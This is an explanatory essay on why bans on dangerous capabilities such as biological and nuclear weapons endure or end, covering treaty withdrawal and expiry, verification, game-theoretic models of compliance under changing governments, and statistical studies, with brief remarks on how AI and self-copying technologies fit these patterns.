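# How long bans on dangerous capabilities last: changes of government, verification, and technologies that copy themselves

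## What a capability ban is and how it can end

A capability ban is a rule against having, building or developing something, usually a kind of weapon, rather than against using it. Governments have written such bans into treaties for generations, and some have lasted much longer than others. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has almost no means of checking compliance. It is still in force and has 189 member states, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, was among the most closely inspected arms agreements ever made. It expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it.

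The different terms of the BWC and New START can explain why one outlasted the other, so the pair is weak evidence that inspection does little to prolong a treaty. The BWC has unlimited duration. New START had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). The two governments extended it in 2021, and it ended on the last day its text allowed. A treaty can also be in force without being obeyed. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the BWC. Durability, the time for which a restriction is both legally in force and obeyed, is therefore harder to measure than a treaty's age.

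### What the rule forbids

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The difference matters most when a government changes. A ban on use lets a state keep a full arsenal, which a new leader who dislikes the ban then inherits. If the previous government obeyed a capability ban, the new leader has to build the weapons first. Breakout, a fast move from compliance to possession of the banned capability, then takes time, and other states may notice it.

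New START was a numerical limit. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Both sides could still modernise their weapons. The warhead count was partly a convention, since the treaty counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A compute threshold, a legal limit stated as the amount of computation used to train an AI model, is also a number that stands in for what lawmakers care about.

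A voluntary moratorium is weaker still, because a government can end it with a public statement and no advance notice. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that after the treaty lapsed, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits only while the United States did the same. Russia had first made the offer in September 2025, for one year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that it did not include verification. The United States never formally answered.

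Some declarations are weaker still and limit nothing. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable for the talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

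Poor distinguishability, meaning that people cannot easily tell a technology's banned use from its permitted uses, is a problem for bans on development but mostly not for bans on use. Biology has this problem because the equipment that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. The BWC forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. These two duties still conflict. At talks in August 2026, some governments pressed for easier access to biological technology while others defended their right to refuse transfers, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes.

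### How restrictions end

Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice. Either side could leave New START if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to state what the events were, but the other side had no say in whether they qualified, and the treaty would end three months after the notice arrived. The BWC uses the same formula. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. When one party leaves a two-party treaty, both are freed from it, but if one party left the BWC, the convention would still bind the other 188.

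Expiry is the easiest ending for a distracted government because it requires no decision. START I, the 1991 treaty that came before New START, expired in December 2009, and for fourteen months the United States and Russia had no inspections of each other's strategic forces. A treaty can also end because a better one replaces it, as when New START replaced a less detailed 2002 agreement on the day it took effect.

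Suspension is less clear-cut. New START had an article on withdrawal but none on suspension, yet President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending it. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying data and attending the treaty's joint commission, and it continued to refuse inspections. The United States called the suspension unlawful, then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The treaty remained formally in force for its last three years, but its verification system was not operating.

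A restriction can also fail without any change to its text. A party may violate it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the BWC, or in the open. From 2019 Iran announced each step it took beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and argued that the American exit entitled it to do so. Many cases fall in between, where the act is visible but the accused party denies responsibility. In November 2026 Britain told the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, in breach of the convention's first article (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia has denied such charges.

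Obsolescence is the slowest way for a ban to end. The rule remains in force and everyone obeys it, but new technology falls outside it. New START's drafters anticipated this and gave each side the right to raise any new kind of strategic weapon in the joint commission, but no right beyond that. By 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, was complaining that the treaty left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, and he wanted any successor to also cover "novel" systems. The BWC is better protected against obsolescence because it bans biological agents by purpose rather than by list, so a newly engineered pathogen falls under the ban without an amendment.

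People who negotiate these treaties disagree about what to do with one that is partly failing, and some are of two minds themselves. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other specialists and studied ten treaties closely. He advises keeping even partly successful agreements, since they may be a step toward the next one, but adds that after repeated violations it can be better to end a treaty, particularly one between two parties, than to keep it as a reminder of what states can ignore. Compliance was one of the criteria for choosing the ten treaties, so they are not a random sample, and his advice is informed professional opinion more than a finding about treaties in general.

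### What changes when a government changes

Turnover is any replacement of those who decide, whether by a new leader, party, regime, state or set of officials. The smallest change is a new leader from the same camp. Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and inspections continued after Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. Political scientists distinguish this from coalition change, in which the new leader depends on different social groups from those that supported the old one. Turnover can save a restriction as well as end one. Joe Biden's arrival in January 2021, a coalition change, came about two weeks before New START was due to lapse, and the treaty was extended in early February.

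Ideology can shift without any change in the ruling party. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party and then accepted inspections of a kind that his predecessors had refused for decades. A change of regime goes further and replaces the institutions through which a country governs itself. Syria joined the CWC under Bashar al-Assad and kept part of its chemical programme hidden. After his fall the new authorities worked with inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026, and Syria regained its rights as a member, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, runs the inspections.)

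Sometimes the state that made a commitment ceases to exist. The Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 and dissolved that December. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine then carried out the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, as the preamble to New START acknowledges. Lawyers call this state succession. Unlike an ordinary election, it raises the question of who now owes the obligation.

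Turnover among officials and experts attracts less notice. A treaty like New START depends on people who know how to read the other side's data and what an inspector may ask to see, and they can retire or lose their posts even if the government stays the same. Bennett's interviewees describe arms control as one long conversation, in which definitions and checking methods are prepared for years or decades before leaders are ready to sign. If they are right, a ministry that lets its specialists go may lose the next treaty as well as the current one.

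### What verification consists of

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties comply. It usually begins with declarations of what each party has and where. Under New START, the United States and Russia kept a common database and notified each other of changes. They had exchanged 23,609 notifications by April 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite.

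Material accounting checks declarations about substances. It is central to safeguards, the declarations, accounts and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear activity. For each period the accountants calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts a period with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and measures 517 at the end. That is three kilograms less than it should have. The difference may be due to theft or measurement error, and at a large plant the error alone can be this big. Such errors matter because the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

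Inspectors then make routine visits to places a party has declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight covered storage, repair and similar sites, including formerly declared ones. Each side used all 18 in 2011, the US State Department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Challenge inspections take place when one party suspects another of a violation. The CWC lets any member demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

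National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring, used without the other side's help. Treaties protect them by forbidding interference and concealment. New START forbade both but allowed the usual cover at missile bases and shelters against the weather. That exception comes from the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. The treaty also barred the public release of site diagrams and geographic coordinates unless both sides agreed.

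Someone must then judge the evidence. In a two-party treaty, each government judges the other. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department said in the same report that Russia had probably been under the warhead ceiling at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant. It had found that Russia broke its duty to accept inspections, but had no proof that Russia broke the limit itself. Larger treaties may give the task of judging to an international body or, like the BWC, offer members little beyond consultation and a complaint to the UN Security Council, where five powers hold a veto.

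The last part of a ban, the response to a violation, is often the weakest. A government can protest, withhold its own data, impose sanctions or leave the ban, but none of these forces the violator to comply.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and classed nearly 40% as having no oversight at all. They conclude that independent verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. But Bennett concluded from his interviews that trust makes a treaty smoother but is not essential so long as each state sees an advantage. Wan and colleagues' claim about trust is less secure than Bennett's, because they worked from a two-day research exercise and a count of treaties by decade cannot show what the negotiators felt.

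### Ten agreements compared

| Agreement | In force from | Verification | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 | Parties may inspect one another's stations | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | National technical means | Ended by US withdrawal, 2002 |
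| BWC | 1975 | Consultation and complaints; no inspectorate | In force |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Inspections until 2001; national technical means | Ended after US withdrawal, 2019 |
| START I | 1994 | Data exchange, inspections, national technical means | Expired 2009 |
| CWC | 1997 | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections by the OPCW | In force |
| Ottawa mine ban | 1999 | Annual reports by the parties themselves | In force; five European parties gave notice in 2025 |
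| JCPOA | 2016 | IAEA monitoring beyond ordinary safeguards | Defunct; US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| New START | 2011 | Data exchange, inspections, national technical means | Expired February 2026 |

All five agreements on this list that have ended were between two powers or a handful, and all five that remain are open to many states. Strength of verification does not separate the two groups. The CWC has a standing inspectorate and 193 parties, the number in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, but the barely verified BWC has survived too. Ten well-known cases cannot establish a cause, though, and members have seriously violated two of the five surviving agreements, the BWC and the CWC.

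The BWC is the only one of the ten that deals mainly with things that can multiply, such as bacteria and viruses, though it also bans toxins, which cannot. Self-replication is a thing's ability to make working copies of itself, with or without human help. A virus does this inside a living cell and a computer worm does it across a network, while an AI model with open weights (trained parameters that its developer has published so that anyone can copy and run it) can spread when people copy it. A single completed violation with a self-copying technology could therefore supply any number of others, whereas each additional hidden missile has to be built. A later government that wanted to restore the ban might be able to destroy only its own copies.

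## What theory predicts about restraint under changing governments

Game theory has a simple explanation for why a powerful state might keep a promise not to arm even though nobody can force it to. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for what it does now. A government obeys a ban as long as it values the other side's continued restraint more than the advantage of cheating today. Turnover matters because a new government may care less about the future than the last one did, or may not want the restraint at all.

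### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two countries have agreed not to build a weapon. Each year in which both comply is worth 3 to each of them. Cheating is worth 5 to the cheater in the year it happens, because the other country finds out only at the end of the year, if at all. If it does find out, both countries arm permanently from the next year, which is worth 1 a year to each.

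Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, and let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any given year. A government that always complies gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A government that cheats for one year, and goes back to complying if nobody notices, gets

5 + δ[p × 1/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × 3/(1 − δ)]

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Subtracting 3δ/(1 − δ) from both sides leaves

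3 ≥ 5 − 2pδ/(1 − δ), and therefore p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

Cheating gains a government 2 now and risks losing it 2 in every later year. For a government with δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 18, so a detection chance of 2/18 (11%) is enough to deter it. For a government with δ = 0.7, the same loss is worth only about 4.7, and the chance of detection has to be at least 3/7 (43%). At δ = 0.5 detection must be certain, and below that no inspection system can deter cheating. The thresholds are the same for a government that plans to cheat every year.

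Insecurity in office can make a government this impatient, even if the country is as patient as ever. If a leader weights next year at 0.9 but cares only about years in power, a 22% chance of losing office each year lowers the effective weight to 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7.

Negotiators who want a ban to last therefore have to design its verification for the least patient government likely to take office, which may be very different from the one they are negotiating with. A system that catches cheating 20% of the time comfortably deters a government whose weight on the future is δ = 0.9, but it won't deter a later government with δ below about 0.83. By then it may be too late to add inspections, because the new government would have to agree to them.

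However, better verification will not keep a government in a ban if it prefers mutual arming. Suppose a new leader expects to win an arms race and values mutual arming at 4 a year and restraint at 3. A year of secret cheating would still be worth 5, but this leader does not need to cheat, because openly using the withdrawal clause is already better than restraint. Raising the chance of detection from 11% to 100% cannot change that, although past inspections may leave the other side better informed about what it now faces.

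The example also assumes that the other side can respond to a violation by building the same weapons, which may not be true if the banned technology can copy itself.

### The odds over many changes of government

Even a small risk of repeal at each change of government adds up. If the risk is 5% each time and the changes are independent, a ban survives n changes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten changes and 8% for fifty. If two countries each change government every five years, ten changes take 25 years and fifty take 125. Cutting the risk to 1% would raise the chance of surviving fifty changes to about 61%.

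Real changes of government are probably not independent, and some of the reasons are encouraging. When two parties alternate in office, the next change often brings back people who have already kept the ban once. Bans also differ in how likely they are to end. Suppose half carry a 1% risk at each change and half carry 9%. The average risk at the first change is still 5%, but about 31% of the bans survive fifty changes, compared with 8% if every ban carried a 5% risk. Nearly all the survivors come from the 1% group. A ban that has outlived many governments is therefore more likely to survive the next change than a new one, even if age has done nothing to strengthen it.

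However, a war or an economic crisis can bring hardliners to power in several countries at once, and when one country leaves a ban, its rivals have a new reason to leave too. A ban's survival through ten changes of government in a calm period may therefore be weak evidence that it would survive an eleventh during a crisis.

### Punishing a leader instead of a state

In the worked example, a country that cheats loses the benefits of restraint for good, even if the leader responsible leaves office within a few years. McGillivray and Smith model a different punishment in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*. Other states refuse to cooperate with a leader they have seen cheating, but only while that leader stays in office. Each government chooses how far to cooperate, and the others observe its choice imperfectly.

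This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader, and they will do so if they would lose less by it than by going without cooperation. With the numbers above and δ = 0.9, a return to restraint from next year is worth 18, so citizens would remove the leader if doing so lost them less than 18. Leaders who are easy to replace risk their jobs by cheating, and McGillivray and Smith conclude that such leaders can credibly commit to deeper and more reliable agreements than leaders who are hard to remove.

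If other states punish the leader who broke a ban rather than the country, a change of leader can repair the ban, because the successor starts with a clean record. This works less well for capabilities than for areas such as trade, because the successor also inherits whatever the old leader built. If other states resume cooperation without insisting on its destruction, the country has gained from the violation. This kind of punishment also does little about a leader who won office by promising to leave the ban, because voters who wanted to leave will not punish the leader for doing so.

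Domestic groups that benefit from compliance can make it hard for a government to leave an agreement, even openly. These groups may include companies, military services that have spent the money freed by the agreement on something else, and officials whose careers depend on it. For example, the CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so a chemical exporter may lose customers if its government leaves.

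The leader who values mutual arming at 4 and restraint at 3 gains 1 a year by leaving the ban, which is worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9 but only about 3.3 at δ = 0.7. If leaving also loses the leader political support worth 5 this year, the patient leader leaves and the impatient one stays. Domestic opposition to leaving therefore has most effect on short-sighted governments, which inspections are least able to deter. At least in this arithmetic, the two protections complement each other. Groups that would profit from arming push governments toward leaving, and a ban can lose its defenders if they retire or find other business.

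### Why governments often cannot agree on enough inspection

In the worked example, negotiators can set the chance of detection as high as they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that negotiators usually cannot do this, because of the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model country B could arm, and country A could respond by attacking or by arming too. B pays a cost k to try, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. B will not cheat secretly on a deal if

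δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because the weapon appears. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The transparency requirement is the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality.

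To raise τ, B usually has to admit inspectors or give up information, and A may then learn where B's defences are weak. If τ is too high, A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum for τ, called the security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the minimum τ is below it.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, the two countries could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. If A would see any cheating at once, cheating would leave both countries where they would have been with no deal, and until then they would save the cost of arming. The deal requires neither trust nor perfect monitoring. Countries are therefore more likely to fail to agree because of what inspections would reveal than because they lack goodwill.

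By this analysis, capability bans are harder to verify than numerical limits. A deal that allows a technically advanced state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few secret weapons matter much more when the state is supposed to have none. The difficulty also depends on which activity is banned. Plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so checking a ban on that step might require access to many military bases.

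Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but those would have needed inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how little war material it had, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

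Talks on the 1987 INF Treaty stalled for a similar reason. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty allowed intrusive but limited inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were protecting bureaucratic waste more than real secrets.

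The arms races they studied, which also include the American dispute with Iraq, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the trade-off seems common. It is harder to know how often it decided the outcome, because officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always object that inspectors might be spies.

The model does not include changes of government, but one could upset a working deal. A new government in B may have more to hide, or may fear a coup that inspectors could assist. A new government in A may be more willing to use what inspectors learned under its predecessor. In either case, a level of access that had suited both sides would no longer do so, even if neither had cheated. Good monitoring was also not enough to preserve the interwar naval limits. Coe and Vaynman note that these limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade,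 until political change in Germany and Japan led those governments to abandon them.

### Which technologies are easiest to limit

Political scientists have sorted technologies by two properties that affect the trade-off. Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors must look to tell military from civilian activity. Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much else inspectors would see in the process.

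| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with several kinds of checking | Warships: limits that rely on intelligence instead of inspections |
| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons: few limits, and little or no inspection |

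Missiles moved from one cell of the table to another between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its larger space rockets from well-known pads. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the two governments reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, which did not require inspections.

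Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT. But the rockets changed over the same few years, and one case isn't enough to tell which change mattered more. If the satellites were the reason, governments should invest in better sensors, whereas if it was the rockets, negotiators could ask the parties to build permitted equipment that looks different from the banned kind.

Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. The organisms are microscopic, and a state can quickly switch its fermenters from vaccines to weapons. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also see drug companies' trade secrets, and perhaps the country's defences against disease. Nuclear plants are also hard to interpret, since the machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can enrich it for a bomb. But they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector there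 learns little about tanks or aircraft. Many governments have therefore accepted inspections at nuclear plants that they would refuse elsewhere.

The two properties predict whether governments will agree on checks better than they predict how long a ban will last. The BWC belongs in the least promising cell of the table, yet it has been in force for 51 years, despite the Soviet violations. Artificial intelligence probably belongs in the same cell, because military and civilian systems can look alike and both sectors are adopting the technology widely. A rule against certain uses avoids some of these inspection problems, but other states can respond only after the harm has happened.

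### Political upheaval as an opportunity

A change of government can endanger existing agreements, but Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political volatility also helps create them. She uses "volatility" to mean domestic change that could plausibly alter foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest. Such change makes other governments less sure that their old view of the country is right.

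In her argument, a rival is either strongly or weakly tempted to break a deal, and a government is most uncertain when it puts the chance of strong temptation at 50%. At 90% or 10%, it has a firm opinion. Volatility moves the government's estimate from either extreme toward the middle, and can do so without convincing it that an enemy has become a friend. What happens next depends on the government's original estimate.

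States that expected each other to cooperate may have relied on informal understandings, because monitoring costs money and reveals secrets. When one of them becomes less predictable, the others hedge by seeking a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement because none seemed worth having. Volatility makes it possible that the rival would now comply, and the potential gain may justify a gamble, which Vaynman calls risking. The rival may well be as untrustworthy as before, so a government will gamble only with heavy monitoring, including inspections. Both routes lead from no formal agreement to a formal one without requiring trust.

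The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan met his advisers in Miami to settle how much verification to demand. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leadership meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty three months later. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made it possible.

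She also collected every formal arms control agreement she could identify and found about 225 since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Her definition is broad enough to cover the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, as well as the BWC. This breadth helps explain why her total is much higher than the 128 agreements Wan and colleagues counted for a slightly shorter period.

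Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, covers agreements from 1816 to 2007. For the statistical tests, she studied pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing. She measured volatility by changes of leader and cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to study whether a pair signed an agreement, and related models to study how much monitoring the agreement contained. Both leadership change and unrest made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes. The effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship between the two states, as her theory predicts.

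The book adds three cases. India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration in 1999, after changes of government in both countries and while relations were improving modestly. Israel and Egypt made peace in 1979, after an election brought a new party to power in Israel and food riots shook Egypt. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed Iran's 2013 election.

This work combines statistics with case studies, which makes it better evidence than a handful of famous treaties. But wars often bring down governments and also end in imposed limits on arms, so part of the link between volatility and agreements may come from war. She also measures only whether states sign, and a condition that helps them sign need not help them comply. India and Pakistan were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir within months of signing the Lahore Declaration. A new American president abandoned the nuclear deal that a change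 of president in Iran had made easier to reach.

Other researchers have found that new leaders make conflict more likely. As Ratner explains in *The Leftovers*, Wu, Licht and Wolford describe a "turnover trap". Foreign rivals do not know what a new leader wants, so the leader has a reason to act tough to build a reputation, and the rivals have a reason to respond in kind. The incentive is strongest for leaders who expect to stay in office long, because they can benefit from the reputation for longer.

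This complicates the repeated game's lesson that a leader who expects a long tenure is the safer partner. Such a leader gains more from continued restraint, but also from a fearsome reputation. Wu, Licht and Wolford see more danger in democracies when the governing coalition changes, and in autocracies when a new leader inherits the old coalition, since that leader can expect a long rule and has great personal control over foreign policy. On average, they found democratic turnover somewhat less dangerous than autocratic turnover.

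Governments can also negotiate with a coming election in mind. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks during which one of the governments may lose office, leaving whatever it has signed by then as its successor's starting point. The threat of replacement can make a deal easier to reach or cause it to fail, depending partly on how far the government's interests differ from those of its voters. These theories do not support a general claim that turnover is good or bad for arms control, because it makes both agreements and crises more likely. Neither Vaynman's tests nor the turnover trap covers how long the agreements last.

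### The sceptics' case

Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), thought most of this effort was wasted. He argued that the hostility that makes limits on arms desirable also prevents states from agreeing to them. Once the hostility fades, agreements become easy to reach but no longer do much.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), extends his argument to the present. She argues that American policy rests on five mistaken beliefs: that trade brings peace, that negotiating improves relations, that American restraint leads others to show restraint, that adversaries reason as Americans do, and that other states will comply. Her evidence runs from the Treaty of Versailles, which she says Germany began violating the day it signed, to Russia's conduct under New START.

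The last belief matters most for durability. Dodge argues that democracies obey treaties to the letter and often go beyond them, while authoritarian rivals ignore any terms that become inconvenient. Elected leaders are then slow to publicise a breach, because no government wants to tell voters that they have become less safe while it was in charge. So a treaty can survive many changes of government while restraining only one side, and it would still count as a success if durability were measured only by whether the treaty remained legally in force.

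She also complains that the United States has lost much of its skill in developing and producing nuclear warheads since it stopped testing them in the 1990s, and she wants it to be able to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years. A supporter of the test ban could welcome this loss, since a president who wanted to resume such tests would have to rebuild capacity first. But if Russia and China have kept more of their capacity, as Dodge says, the delay mainly affects the side that obeyed the ban.

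The INF Treaty is the best-documented evidence against Gray's view in this literature, although it does not refute him. The two governments negotiated it while American officials still disagreed about Soviet intentions, and they included intrusive inspections because they did not trust each other. That fits Vaynman's account better than the idea that peace came first. Gray could answer that Gorbachev was already ending the Cold War, whatever American officials believed. Vaynman's larger sample weakens the claim that rivals can agree only after they have reconciled. It does not address the claim that the agreements achieved little, and she acknowledges that her book starts by assuming arms control has benefits.

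Coe and Vaynman's interwar cases are evidence against part of that second claim. The naval limits saved money for more than a decade for powers that were still competing in other weapons, so they were neither impossible nor trivial. But they did not prevent another arms race or a world war. Dodge counts the same treaties as failures because Japan and Germany built beyond the permitted tonnage, though Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty of 1922. Whether such a treaty counts as a success depends on whether ten years of restraint is worth having if rearmament follows.

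Dodge's point about ignored breaches is harder to dismiss, because in the theory of repeated games restraint depends on punishment. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that anybody acts on it. If inspectors would catch 40% of violations a year but the other government would respond to only one in four of those, the yearly chance of punishment is 10%. That is below the 11% needed to deter even the patient government in the worked example.

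Democracies sometimes respond to breaches, as the United States did when Russia violated New START. Dodge chose her cases to illustrate mistakes, so they are not evidence of how often governments overlook breaches. Her remedies are less radical than Gray's title. She would give every American negotiating team a group of internal critics, and have Congress require the administration to state the consequences of likely violations before they happen. She concedes that such a document could not bind a later Congress or president.

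## What statistics on treaties and governments show

There have been too few capability bans for a large statistical study of how new governments treat the commitments they inherit. Vaynman's set of about 225 arms control agreements includes limits on numbers as well as bans. To get more cases, political scientists have studied other relations between states, such as alliances and arms sales. Their results apply to bans only to the extent that governments treat bans in similar ways.

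### New leaders and inherited commitments

The closest evidence on coalition change concerns alliances. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) used new data on coalition changes to test whether they led states to end alliances before the scheduled date. It covered alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. Coalition change made early termination more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies, even though democracies replace their leaders more often.

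Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to three other areas. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course. The statistics on alliances, economic sanctions and voting in the UN General Assembly fit this argument, but those on trade do not. In trade, a change in the coalition supporting the leader made a policy shift more likely in both democracies and non-democracies.

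Part of the difference between democracies and autocracies may come from how researchers define coalition change. In a widely used dataset that Mattes and Leeds helped build, a democracy has a coalition change whenever the new leader belongs to a different party. An autocracy has one only when a new clique or regime takes over, so replacing one general with another from the same junta does not count. Two moderate parties that alternate in office may differ much less than a monarchy and the revolutionaries who overthrow it.

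The alliance results also leave out expiry, which is how START I and New START ended. Leeds and colleagues looked for terminations before the scheduled date, so a government that let an alliance expire would not count as having broken it. The results do not cover secret violations either.

Arms purchases show that even large political changes can leave a security relationship intact. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expected countries with new leaders to order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers, because the suppliers would be unsure what the new leader might do with the weapons. He tested this on orders for major conventional weapons from 1950 to 2022, checking whether a customer placed at least one order with a recent supplier in the year after the customer's leader changed. His fullest models controlled for lasting features of each pair of countries, worldwide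 events in each year, wealth, military spending, wars and alliances.

Mehrl found no significant effect from a change of leader in any of his four main models. In one model, a change of coalition lowered the probability of an order by 1.5%, which he considers negligible. He also did not find the expected fall in probability in autocracies, including those where one person holds most of the power.

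An average can still hide individual countries that stopped supplying arms. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, Russia and China continued to supply it. But Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam, which had supplied Myanmar in the five years before the coup, no longer appeared among the reported suppliers. Mehrl's measure also records only whether a customer ordered anything, so a country that halved its purchases would look the same as one that kept them steady.

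Arms sales may be stable because armies need spare parts and training for the weapons they already own. If so, that stability gives little reason to expect bans to last, since a ban doesn't leave a country with equipment that only a treaty partner can maintain.

### Countries that leave and come back

Governments often threaten to leave international organisations, but about 90% of these threats are not carried out, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The brief summarises their 2025 book, for which they searched news archives and other records and found 488 exits since 1914. That total includes suspensions, in which the other members force a country out. There were 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or between three and four a year across all countries and organisations.

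Using statistical tests and case studies, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the countries most likely to withdraw are those that have come to want different policies from the other members and those whose power is declining. A declining country will have less influence later, so it has a reason to press for changes now. They conclude that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to renegotiate. They found no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, which are both far more common than withdrawal.

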